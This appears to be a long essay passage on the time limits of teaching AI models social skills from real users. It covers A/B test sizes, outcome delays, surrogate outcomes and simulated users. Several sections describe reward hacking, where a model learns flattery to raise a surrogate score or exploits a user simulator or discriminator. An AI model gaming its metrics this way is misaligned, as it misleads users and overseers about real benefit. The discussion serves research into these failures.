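A large product can easily test the tutor's ten opening lines. Suppose about half of pupils attempt a problem. Under the formula used earlier for thumbs ratings, it takes 40,000 pupils per line, or 400,000 in all, to detect a difference of one percentage point. Comparing ten lines at once requires a somewhat larger sample to avoid being misled by chance. If three lines remain, a second round with four million pupils per line could detect a difference of a tenth of a point, and smaller differences hardly matter.

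Pupils respond within minutes. If each round lasts a week, so that it includes both weekday and weekend pupils, the developer has its answer in two weeks. The limit on deployments adds no delay, because there is only one stage.

Learning to write new lines takes longer than learning to choose among old ones. Judging by the mathematics experiments, training the model to do it would take between six and 120 updates, depending on the batch size, though people's reactions are a much noisier signal than a correct answer. At five hours per round, even 120 rounds would take only 25 days.

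Good ideas may depend on earlier ones. The tutor might find that pupils respond well when it admits that fractions are confusing. This could suggest opening with a mistake for the pupil to correct, which could then suggest letting the pupil play the teacher. Each idea leads to new lines to test. A product with more users can test those lines sooner, but it can't test lines that nobody has thought of yet. Still, the wait between ideas is days at most, and a language model can propose hundreds of variations without waiting for pupils. For a skill like this, large numbers of users remove most of the human-speed limit.

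### A worked example: guiding a year-long project

Suppose that an AI guides people through opening a restaurant, which takes a year and involves about two important decisions a week, or 100 stages. With 10 dimensions and a million restaurants per round, the expression from Huang and colleagues again equals 12.5. If the developer has to wait until the end of the year to judge each round, and the unknown constant is one, learning takes twelve and a half years. A billion restaurants per round would reduce this to about nine years, but that number is unrealistic. With a more plausible 10,000, learning would take nearly seventeen years.

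This estimate is very sensitive to the number of stages. If only a dozen decisions depend on one another, the expression falls to 1.5 with a million restaurants, and most of the learning can come from the large number of restaurants. Reed and Patel could therefore both be right about different projects.

A restaurant's success or failure is a single outcome that depends on many decisions, so the gradient is extremely noisy. The critical batch size is therefore probably enormous, and every additional restaurant is useful. Yet if each update needs restaurants that have followed the latest advice for a full year, even the six updates in the fastest mathematics run would take six years. Making many updates from each year's data would help, but if restaurants are anything like mathematics problems, the first year's data would produce only part of the gain.

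The model's existing knowledge could matter more than any of this. In the lock example, people guessed each digit with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Suppose instead that they have some idea of how the lock works and are right half the time. A million people can then get about 20 dials further in each round instead of six, and open the lock in about five rounds instead of 17. If they are right nine times in ten, about 27 of the million will get all 100 digits right in the first round. Better guesses reduce the number of rounds far more than a thousandfold increase in people would.

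A language model has read many accounts of how restaurants succeed and fail, so it doesn't start by guessing at random. A mistake also matters less in running a restaurant than in entering a lock's code. An owner who chose a bad menu in March can change it in April and still provide useful evidence about hiring staff in June. But unlike a lock, which opens only for the right code, a restaurant can do well despite bad advice because it is on a good street, so the developer would have to separate the 27 owners who got everything right from those who were lucky.

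These theorems describe the hardest problem that fits certain assumptions and do not measure any actual social skill. Huang and colleagues prove that some hundred-stage problems need many deployments, but they do not show that opening a restaurant or managing a team is one of those problems. Results from Meta's chatbot team suggest that a handful of rounds may not be enough even for casual conversation, since seven of its eight monthly versions still raised engagement, though the team also changed the product in other ways. A better test would give copies of the same model the same total number of real conversations, divided into one, five or fifty rounds, and compare how well each copy negotiates or advises at the end.

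## Results that take weeks or years to appear

Each round of learning has to wait for its result, even if a skill requires only a few rounds. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move abroad for a partner's job may answer its follow-up questions within ten seconds, but may need two years to find out whether the move was good for the marriage. The ten seconds are latency, and the two years are outcome delay. Premise 6 is that outcomes arrive soon enough to be useful for training.

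For some skills, results appear quickly. A tutor can set a test problem at the end of the lesson, and an agent negotiating for a used car usually gets a final price within days. It takes much longer to find out whether advice about careers, marriages or managing people was right, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model several times.

### Five rounds at three speeds

Suppose learning a skill takes five rounds, each depending on the results of the one before. Even if the conversations and updates took no time, learning it would take at least five times as long as the results of one round take to appear, no matter how many users there were.

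| Outcome delay | Example of a result | Minimum for five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | A pupil passes a short test after the lesson | 5 hours |
| Two weeks | A job application leads to an interview | 10 weeks |
| One year | A new manager's team is still intact | 5 years |

Including Composer's five-hour update cycle would add about a day to each total, which raises the first from 5 hours to 30 but barely changes the others. Faster updates therefore help a great deal only when results arrive quickly.

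A developer could try to get around this by starting a new group of users every week instead of waiting a year for one group's results. After the first year, a new set of year-long results would arrive every week, which looks like 52 rounds a year.

But the group that starts in week 2 can't benefit from the first group's results, because those are still almost a year away. The earliest group that can use them starts in week 53, and its results arrive at the end of the second year. The developer has 52 parallel chains of learning, each advancing one round a year. It can try 52 ideas a year instead of one, but an improvement that builds on four earlier ones still takes five years.

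### How Google users learned to ignore ads

Some results are slow because people's habits change slowly, even though each reaction is immediate. A person searching on Google clicks an ad or skips it within seconds. After months of poor ads, the same person may stop looking at ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can make people more likely to look at ads in the future.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google measured this. An ordinary A/B test was not enough. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks straight away, and the slow change in habits is so much smaller that a seasonal shift or an unrelated update to the search engine can hide it. The team found it basically impossible to correct for such shifts with statistics, so it changed the experiment:

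1. Two groups first see the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the new arrangement of ads and the other keeps the old one.
3. Both groups then see the same ads again. If one group now clicks less, the difference must come from what its members learned during those three months.

This method gives no answer until the three months are over. To track the change as it happened, the team added a third group, picked again at random each day. Its members saw the new arrangement only on that day and the old one otherwise. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads, so a difference in clicking showed how much the long-term group's habits had changed.

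Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level, roughly along the curve

L(t) = L∞(1 − e^(−kt))

where L(t) is the change in habits after time t, L∞ is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten cases.

A developer that knows k can measure L(t) early and calculate L∞ without waiting for it. If a change follows this curve and reaches half its final effect after a month, its effect after one week is about 15 per cent of the final effect. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting that 15 per cent takes about 45 times as many people as detecting the full effect. ChatGPT has enough users for this, so here a large number of users can replace some of the waiting.

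However, someone first has to find k, and Google did so by running studies that mostly lasted about three months each. Hohnhold and colleagues remark that it is odd to have "extremely small data" at Google. Their models also worked less well for changes to the page's design than for changes to the ads.

The results led Google to give more weight, starting in 2011, to whether users were satisfied after clicking an ad. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test might have favoured showing more ads.

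### How often early and late results disagree

Companies that run online experiments have plenty of experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely look good at first and turn out badly, or the reverse. Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95 per cent of them it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

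This is encouraging for premise 6, but many of the exceptions involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent on Facebook | More time spent after a year |
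| Facebook relaxed its rules against clickbait and similar content for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |

In all three cases, lower quality increased use at first and reduced it later. A flattering chatbot might follow the same pattern. OpenAI said GPT-4o became flattering partly because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Effects can also keep their direction but change greatly in size. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, in which the effects of playing more adverts were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7 per cent at first, but later by only 2.5 per cent.

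The workshop's participants warn that systematic evidence is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies reserve them for their most important changes and tend to end them early when a change is obviously bad. The long-term results are mostly business measures, such as watch time and daily users, which may be a poor guide to whether a person who took a chatbot's advice is better off.

### Chatbot trials that last for weeks

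A few researchers have measured what happens to chatbot users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

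Questionnaires measured how lonely people felt, how much they socialised with other people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use had become compulsive or harmful. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The randomized comparisons are more informative. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded among heavy users. Holding usage constant partly undoes the random assignment in this last comparison, because the voices themselves led people to talk for longer.

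People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

A developer that judged these versions by minutes of use could have learned within days to prefer the expressive voice, which people used for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. To learn anything about loneliness or dependence, it would have needed the questionnaires and the full month. Participants sent and received over 300,000 messages during the study. ChatGPT receives that many in about ten seconds, but more traffic could not have shortened the 28 days each person spent using the chatbot. Fang and colleagues caution that even 28 days may be too short to see the longer-term effects.

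In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, and immediately after the conversation it had been slightly worse.

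At the follow-up, the researchers asked everyone whether the advice had made them feel better. People who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but this was equally true of those who had received only tips about hobbies. This matters for training because a developer that waited three weeks and then collected grateful messages might conclude that its career advice worked, when people who act on any suggestion may tend to report feeling better. The developer would also need a comparison group.

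Later trials have not generally been longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted three weeks and notes that earlier ones ran for three to five. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 992 people relationship advice over only five days. Even in that time, repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent and close the AI seemed, an effect that a test based on a single conversation would have missed.

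The longest recent study followed people for about a year, but it was not an experiment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with other people in person.

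The researchers controlled for people's initial well-being, but they measured chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots, rather than the other way round. Almost two thirds of the original participants are also missing from the follow-up data. OpenAI could fix both problems by randomly assigning a million users to different versions and paying them to answer a survey a year later, but it would still have to wait a year for the results.

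### Predicting a late result from early ones

The usual remedy is a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts a later result. Cancer researchers, for example, may judge a drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction:

1. Take historical records that contain both the early measurements and the late result, and learn to predict one from the other. The prediction is the *surrogate index*, E[Y | S, X], which is the expected late result Y for a person with early measurements S and background X.
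2. Run a short experiment and record only the early measurements.
3. Calculate the index for every participant. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. Years before these pupils graduate, the index predicts that smaller classes will raise their graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

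This works under three assumptions. One is that people in the experiment were assigned fairly, which randomisation ensures. Another is that the historical records are comparable, so that the same early measurements mean the same thing in both sets of data. The World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests caution about using Mexican records to predict the late effects of job training from early effects measured in Guatemala.

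The most demanding assumption is *surrogacy*, which requires that the treatment affect the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. For example, two pupils with the same background and test scores must have the same prospects, even if only one of them was in a small class.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of results from a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to build an index that predicts later employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. Six quarters of data were enough for the index to come close to Riverside's actual nine-year effect. The index also reduced the standard error by 35 per cent, because it leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

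This would let someone improving a training programme complete five dependent rounds in seven and a half years instead of 45.

Surrogacy may fail for class size. Small classes may help pupils earn more as adults by improving skills such as self-control, which standardised tests don't fully capture. An index based on those tests would then miss part of the benefit. Similarly, if an AI adviser teaches someone to handle disagreements without its help, the benefit may last for years without appearing in that week's ratings or messages.

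Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index on nine long-running trials in poorer countries. It underestimated beneficial long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They suspect this was partly because important early measurements were missing. An error of that size is tolerable if the true effect is large, but a developer looking for many small improvements could miss a real gain of 0.05 entirely.

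An index can also overstate the long-term benefit of a change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that early engagement and later retention may have a common cause. For example, people with a lot of free time use a product more this week and are more likely to still use it next year. A change that gets busy people to use the product more this week doesn't give them more free time, so the index overstates how much the change will improve retention. In the worst case, the change raises engagement but lowers retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

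### Products that keep acting on people

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Hands Make Light Work* that a chatbot can also violate surrogacy because, unlike a training programme that ends, it keeps talking to its users. If a new version of the product is still affecting people in its sixth week, their behaviour in the first three weeks can't carry the whole effect.

Their alternative treats each past experiment as a single data point. Using records of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they find past experiments whose early effects resemble a new experiment's effects during its first 20 days, and use them to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. If effects of a certain kind usually fade by half, the prediction accounts for this without anyone having to know why they fade.

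The method needs many finished long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many companies have too few. It can also find a false relationship between early and late effects. If the people in one group happen to be unusually active, they may look good both early and late, even when the change did nothing. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect on one half and the late effect on the other. Larger experiments also reduce the problem. A company with a lot of traffic can therefore learn more reliable surrogates, but only from long experiments that have already finished.

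### Learning before the full result arrives

A developer can estimate a long-term result from the data collected so far, without relying on a single early measurement or waiting for the full result. Suppose the goal is for a listener to return to a recommended podcast on as many of the next 60 days as possible. After ten days, the service has data for a sixth of that period and can estimate the rest from how earlier listeners behaved.

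*Impatient Bandits* (2023) applies this idea to podcast recommendations, treated as a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm starts with a prediction for each podcast, based on past data, and revises it as each day's listening data arrives. It recommends each podcast in proportion to how likely it is to be the best, so it still recommends a podcast to some listeners when its prediction is uncertain, but soon stops if the podcast is clearly failing.

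The researchers tried this on 200 podcasts and compared it with three alternatives. One waited for complete results and did badly, because it had to recommend podcasts blindly until the first results came in. Another relied on listening up to the second day. The third was an imaginary learner that received every complete result at once. The new algorithm beat the two realistic alternatives and came closer than they did to matching the imaginary learner.

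The gain from using early feedback depends on how well it predicts later behaviour. A later paper of the same name, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), compares cases in which early feedback is weakly, moderately or highly informative. In its simulations, the algorithm is given a correct statistical model of how early and late behaviour are related. A developer would have to learn that model from past data.

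Learning from early signs might work for job hunting, because an interview, an offer and a first performance review each reveal something about the final result. Advice to stay in a difficult marriage may produce no clear sign of its effect for years. The podcast algorithm only had to choose from a fixed list. It could drop a bad podcast after ten days, but it didn't have to create a better one, which would have required knowing how the last one turned out.

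*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business that chose which customers to target using a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from early data. After the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the 18 months of revenue the business eventually received. Choosing customers to raise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the business was already doing. Predicted long-term revenue was a better target than early revenue, though both relied on early data.

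### Training a model on its own surrogate

Testing a new version against a surrogate measure is less risky than training a model to increase that measure. Suppose an index uses how confident users say they feel the day after asking for advice to predict whether they will get a raise. In the old records, confident people got more raises because most of them were confident after preparing well. A model trained to increase confidence may learn to praise users, because praise increases confidence faster than preparation does. The index then predicts more raises, but the number of raises stays the same.

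This is reward hacking again, and researchers can't detect it from the old records, because the index was accurate for the conversations in them. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar failure, which they call metric gaming. A company might find that people who are active on day seven are usually still active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification on day seven. Activity on day seven will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as well as it did.

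Adding more measurements makes this harder. The index could include whether the user rehearsed the conversation, asked for a meeting and reported back on it. But a model can learn to encourage people to book meetings they aren't ready for. Specialists at the workshop also preferred simple surrogates, partly because people lose trust in an index when nobody can explain why it changed.

To find out whether the index still predicts raises a year later, the developer has to follow users of the new model for a year. Checking an older model's users doesn't help, since training may have given the new model a new way to increase the index without leading to raises. If the developer releases a version every month, it will have released twelve more by the time it knows whether the index worked for this one.

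A surrogate can still save a lot of time. Suppose the skill needs five rounds and the index produces a result in two weeks. The rounds take ten weeks, and following users of the final version for a year brings the total to 62 weeks, compared with five years without the index. If the index becomes unreliable after every two rounds, and the developer spends a year checking it each time before going on, there are three year-long checks, including the final one, and the total is about three years and two months. The checks take three of those years, so the saving depends on how long the index stays valid under training.

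The developer could keep training while it waits for each check, but if the index turns out to have failed early on, the developer may have spent a year teaching the model to be reassuring. The developer could also limit how much each new version differs from the last, as Meta did when it capped its win rates. This would keep old evidence relevant for longer but require more rounds.

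## Practising on models of users instead of waiting for people

A surrogate outcome predicts how a conversation will turn out. A developer can also train a model to predict what the person will say next, and let the assistant practise on this *simulated user*. It replies in seconds, and bad advice can't harm it. The developer would then need real people only to check the results. If this works, it removes most of the remaining delay, including waits that extra users can't shorten.

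Reward models already stand in for people to some extent. Meta's reward model predicted how new versions of a chatbot would change the rate of heart reactions from users, with a correlation of 0.95. But a reward model only scores a reply and doesn't respond to it as a user would, so it is bad at valuing replies whose benefits come later in the conversation.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One assistant writes it immediately, but makes it delete punctuation and common words too, which the user didn't ask for. Another first asks which splitting tool the user prefers. A model that scored the replies for helpfulness preferred the first, because it looked more complete. To give the question its due, the researchers simulated the next few turns and calculated

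value of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

where R scores the whole conversation on whether the user got the right result, how much text it took and how engaging the assistant was. The question then scored much higher, because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

### Training a model to write the user's side

The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell a chatbot to act like one. But developers train chatbots to be cooperative, thorough and clear, and real users often aren't. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead started with a model that had learned only from ordinary text and taught it to write the human side of WildChat conversations:

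1. Another model summarises what the user wanted from each conversation, leaving out the details.
2. The model in training receives this summary and the conversation up to some point, and learns to produce the user's next message.
3. After the assistant's last answer, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

A developer needs the summary to steer the simulated user towards a particular task, but a simulated user given a very detailed summary would just repeat it.

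The simulator's training data contained 343,951 conversations, with about 700,000 messages from users. ChatGPT receives that many messages in 24 seconds, so a large developer could train a simulator on far more.

To test its realism, the researchers used conversations from people who were not in the training data. They measured *perplexity*,

perplexity = e^(−average log P(token))

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token the person actually wrote. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Their larger model, UserLM-8b, scored 4.3. A chatbot of the same size, told to play a user, scored 21.4.

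They also tested how the simulators behaved.

| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Refuses to answer its own question for the assistant | 39% | 94% | – |
| Sticks to its request when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | – |

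GPT-4o succeeded in helping simulated users with mathematics and programming 74.6 per cent of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 per cent of the time when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but they had no real people do the same tasks. UserLM-8b also left out more of the required details than GPT-4o did and often added demands of its own, which may have caused some of the failures.

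Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a simulator for conveying the whole request and for writing messages that a second model, the *discriminator*, could not tell from real ones. When the discriminator was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 updates to exploit it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. This made the simulator less natural than one trained with no reward for naturalness, so the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 updates.

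They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80 per cent of the request, ended properly, avoided basic errors and passed for human on at least one of three detectors. Of their simulator's conversations, 46.2 per cent were valid, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator, 6.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2 per cent for real conversations. When requests had seven parts, only 13 per cent of the simulator's conversations were valid, compared with 82 per cent of real ones.

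Passing one detector in three is a lenient standard. The researchers also trained a separate detector for each simulator they tested. Conversations from their own simulator received an average 9 per cent chance of being real from its detector, while real conversations averaged 96 per cent across all these detectors. But a hundred valid simulated conversations cost only about 11 cents, whereas Wu and colleagues paid people $10 for each conversation in their own study.

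It is unclear what a simulator should learn to imitate, because a real person could have replied in many ways and the log records only one. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a simulator when a language model, given the user's history, can't tell the simulator's reply from the real one, even if the wording differs. Gul and colleagues got poor results when they used language models to judge naturalness, though their judges had a different task.

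### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly compared simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers of an airline or a shop, with the same 165 tasks and the same AI agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its success rate and its ratings of the agent matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

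The simulators were mostly too easy to deal with. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15 per cent of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49 per cent. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. An assistant that practised on these simulators might never learn to handle an impatient customer who has lost an order number.

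Simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of its human-likeness were higher than people's by 55 per cent of the scale. Replacing those ratings with an automatic check of the shop's database didn't solve the problem, because people considered 70.6 per cent of the failures it recorded to be successes.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap. They give the agent's success rate as 82 to 84 per cent with newer chatbots as customers and 63.6 per cent with people. Zhou and colleagues reported the same figure for people, but they used an older agent than the one *MIMESIS* names. If the human figure comes from the older agent, part of the gap may reflect a better agent.

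UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the customer-service tasks, lower than many ordinary chatbots. Zhou and colleagues think it was too weak to follow complicated instructions, which would also explain why the agent did worse with it than with people. A simulator trained on general chat may imitate airline customers poorly. More specialised training seems to help with some of these problems. In *OdysSim* (2026), a small purpose-built simulator scored 93.2 for reacting to the agent as people do, almost the same as the 93.5 that groups of people scored when compared with one another.

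The comparison is imperfect because the people were acting too. A participant pretending to have missed a flight may be more patient than someone who really has. If so, the gap between simulators and real customers is even larger than the one measured.

### What real people thought of the trained assistants

A simulated user may be useful for training even if it does not imitate a person convincingly. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the user. They then asked 201 people to write a document with the help of the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask more questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner. The instructed version slowed people down because it asked unnecessary questions.

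Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found no such benefit from practising on a chatbot that played the user. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. In a study, 283 people compared two assistants' answers at every turn of a writing task.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
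|---|---|---|
| Trained on a chatbot playing a user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on a simulator fitted to WildChat users, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fitted simulator, against trained on the chatbot | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The two studies used similar writing tasks, and Suh and colleagues adapted their simulated user's instructions from *CollabLLM*. However, their assistant was smaller and their reward was different. *CollabLLM* explicitly rewarded saving the user's time, which could help even if the simulated user isn't very realistic. Practising on a chatbot may therefore still be useful, but fitting the simulator to real people clearly helped when everything else stayed the same.

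Making the fitted simulator larger helped further. In an automated test on real users' requests, the assistant beat the untrained one 67.9 per cent of the time after practising on a 7-billion-parameter simulator and 75.0 per cent after practising on a 32-billion-parameter one. Using a larger model to play a user without fitting it brought no significant improvement. This favours companies with a lot of deployment traffic, because they have the data a realistic simulator needs. But the gains were in qualities such as clarity and detail, with no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness.

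Phan and colleagues trained their simulator to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to answer a clarifying question. An agent that practised on it averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar users, compared with 26.1 for one that practised on GPT-5.5. Those nine users were also simulated, so the test won't reveal any fault they all share, such as being too easily satisfied.

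### Leaving familiar conversations behind

Jackson and colleagues say Cursor also trains Composer on live use because users are much harder to simulate than the computer that runs Composer's commands. They write that modelling users "unavoidably introduces modeling error". Composer's users react within an hour, so Cursor can avoid that error without waiting long. The developer of a career-advice product would have to wait much longer for feedback, so it might reasonably accept more error.

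The error also grows as training proceeds. A simulator learns how people responded to what earlier assistants said, but training changes what the assistant says. Suppose an assistant used to draft speeches for people asking for a raise, but now plays a hostile boss so they can rehearse. If the logs contain no such rehearsals, the simulator has to predict from quite different conversations whether real users would find the rehearsal useful or get upset and leave.

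Training favours whatever the simulator overrates, so these mistakes do more harm than random ones would. If simulated users are too grateful for rehearsals, the assistant will suggest more of them, and the conversations will become less like those in the logs. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". In its experiment, an agent's training reward kept rising while its performance on a separate test fell. Making the simulated user's replies more varied prevented most of the damage.

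Mistakes also accumulate within a conversation. If each simulated reply has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unrealistic, a five-turn conversation has a 77 per cent chance of containing none. At twenty turns, that falls to 36 per cent.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. This limits the effect of the simulator's errors, but an assistant trained on only two simulated turns at a time can't learn a strategy whose benefits appear after ten. They also suggest retraining the simulator on conversations with the latest assistant, which again requires waiting for people, though less often.

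Their experiments give some evidence that a simulator doesn't fail as soon as conditions change. They fitted a second simulator to later WildChat conversations, in which people were mostly talking to newer models. When tested with this second simulator, the assistant trained with the first one scored 82.8 out of 100, compared with 76.8 for the best assistant trained with a chatbot playing a user. However, the conversations had at most five turns, and both sets of users came from the same website.

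### A thousand rounds and one wait

Suppose a skill needs 1,000 successive rounds, and a round with real people takes two weeks. Learning it entirely from people would take 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. If a simulated round takes ten minutes, all 1,000 rounds take about a week. A final round with real people, to check the result, brings the total to about three weeks.

This works only if the simulator stays accurate for all 1,000 rounds. If it stays accurate for m rounds at a time, the total is

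T = R × s + (R/m) × C

where R is the number of rounds, s the length of a simulated round and C the length of a live check, including retraining the simulator.

| Rounds before the simulator needs a check | Live checks | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 10 | 21 weeks |
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 38 years |

Faster computers hardly change the lower rows. If the simulator needs checking every ten rounds, halving the length of a simulated round saves three and a half days out of nearly four years. The developer would save much more time with a simulator that needed checking only every twenty rounds.

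Nobody seems to have measured m for a real skill. Phan and colleagues ran 100 updates against a fixed simulator and still saw improvement with other simulated users. But the simulator that Gul and colleagues trained needed only 75 updates to exploit a fixed discriminator. That number may not apply to an assistant exploiting a simulator, but assuming 1,000 safe rounds looks optimistic.

A large user base makes the live checks more useful. After 1,000 simulated rounds, the developer can release ten saved versions, from rounds 100, 200 and so on, to separate groups of users in the same two weeks. If results with real users improve up to round 300 and then get worse, the developer can return to the round-300 version, retrain the simulator on the new conversations and continue. At 300 good rounds per check, the developer would reach 1,000 after four checks, in about ten weeks. A small company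 with only enough users to test the final version would learn that something had gone wrong but couldn't tell at which round it began.

The two-week check works better for job applications than for marriages. If an outcome takes a year to appear, ten successive checks take ten years. The simulator would also have to predict a year of someone's life, while the studies above simulate a few turns of chat. A surrogate outcome could shorten the checks, but the developer would then rely on two predictions, the simulator's and the surrogate's, and training could exploit errors in either.

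### Preferences that do not exist yet

Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed objects that some preferences don't exist until people encounter the product, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to recover.

Reed compares this to preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed plans alone for weeks, but the game stops matching the plan about five minutes in, once the other players start making their own moves.

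The argument is convincing for new kinds of product. Before AI companions existed, people couldn't say how they would feel about one after six months, and there were no records of it. The argument is less convincing for many of the skills in question, because discouraged pupils, angry customers and nervous employees existed long before chatbots, and a new way of explaining fractions doesn't entirely change how pupils behave.

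A simulator also doesn't have to be right about everyone to help a developer choose what to test next. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating agents by comparing many of them with simulators and then having people try a smaller set of tasks.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 new ways to open a lesson, whose true quality follows a bell curve, and can test 20 of them on people. If it picks the 20 at random, the best will be about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. If it picks the 20 that a simulator scores highest, and those scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality, the best will be about 2.9 standard deviations better. A perfect simulator would raise this to just 3.2. A mediocre simulator is therefore very useful, as long as the developer uses the tests on people to make the final choice.

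If Reed is right about a particular product, the correlation will be close to zero, and the simulator's 20 will be no better than 20 chosen at random. The developer would lose little by trying, since the live test would still find the best of them. A negative correlation would be worse, because the simulator would discard the best ideas before anyone saw them. This could happen if simulated users like flattery and real pupils learn less from it. Including a few randomly chosen openings in each live test would help reveal the problem.

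Reed's argument is mainly about a sealed-off AI, and a developer that keeps returning to real users isn't sealed off. Simulation reduces how often the developer has to wait for those users, but if Reed is right, some waits will probably remain wherever a product changes what people want.

Even the way people adjust to a new product may become partly predictable. Google's users, for example, adjusted to ten different changes in its ads at about the same speed. A simulator trained on how people adjusted to several earlier products might predict how they will adjust to the next one, but its developer would first have to spend months watching real people.
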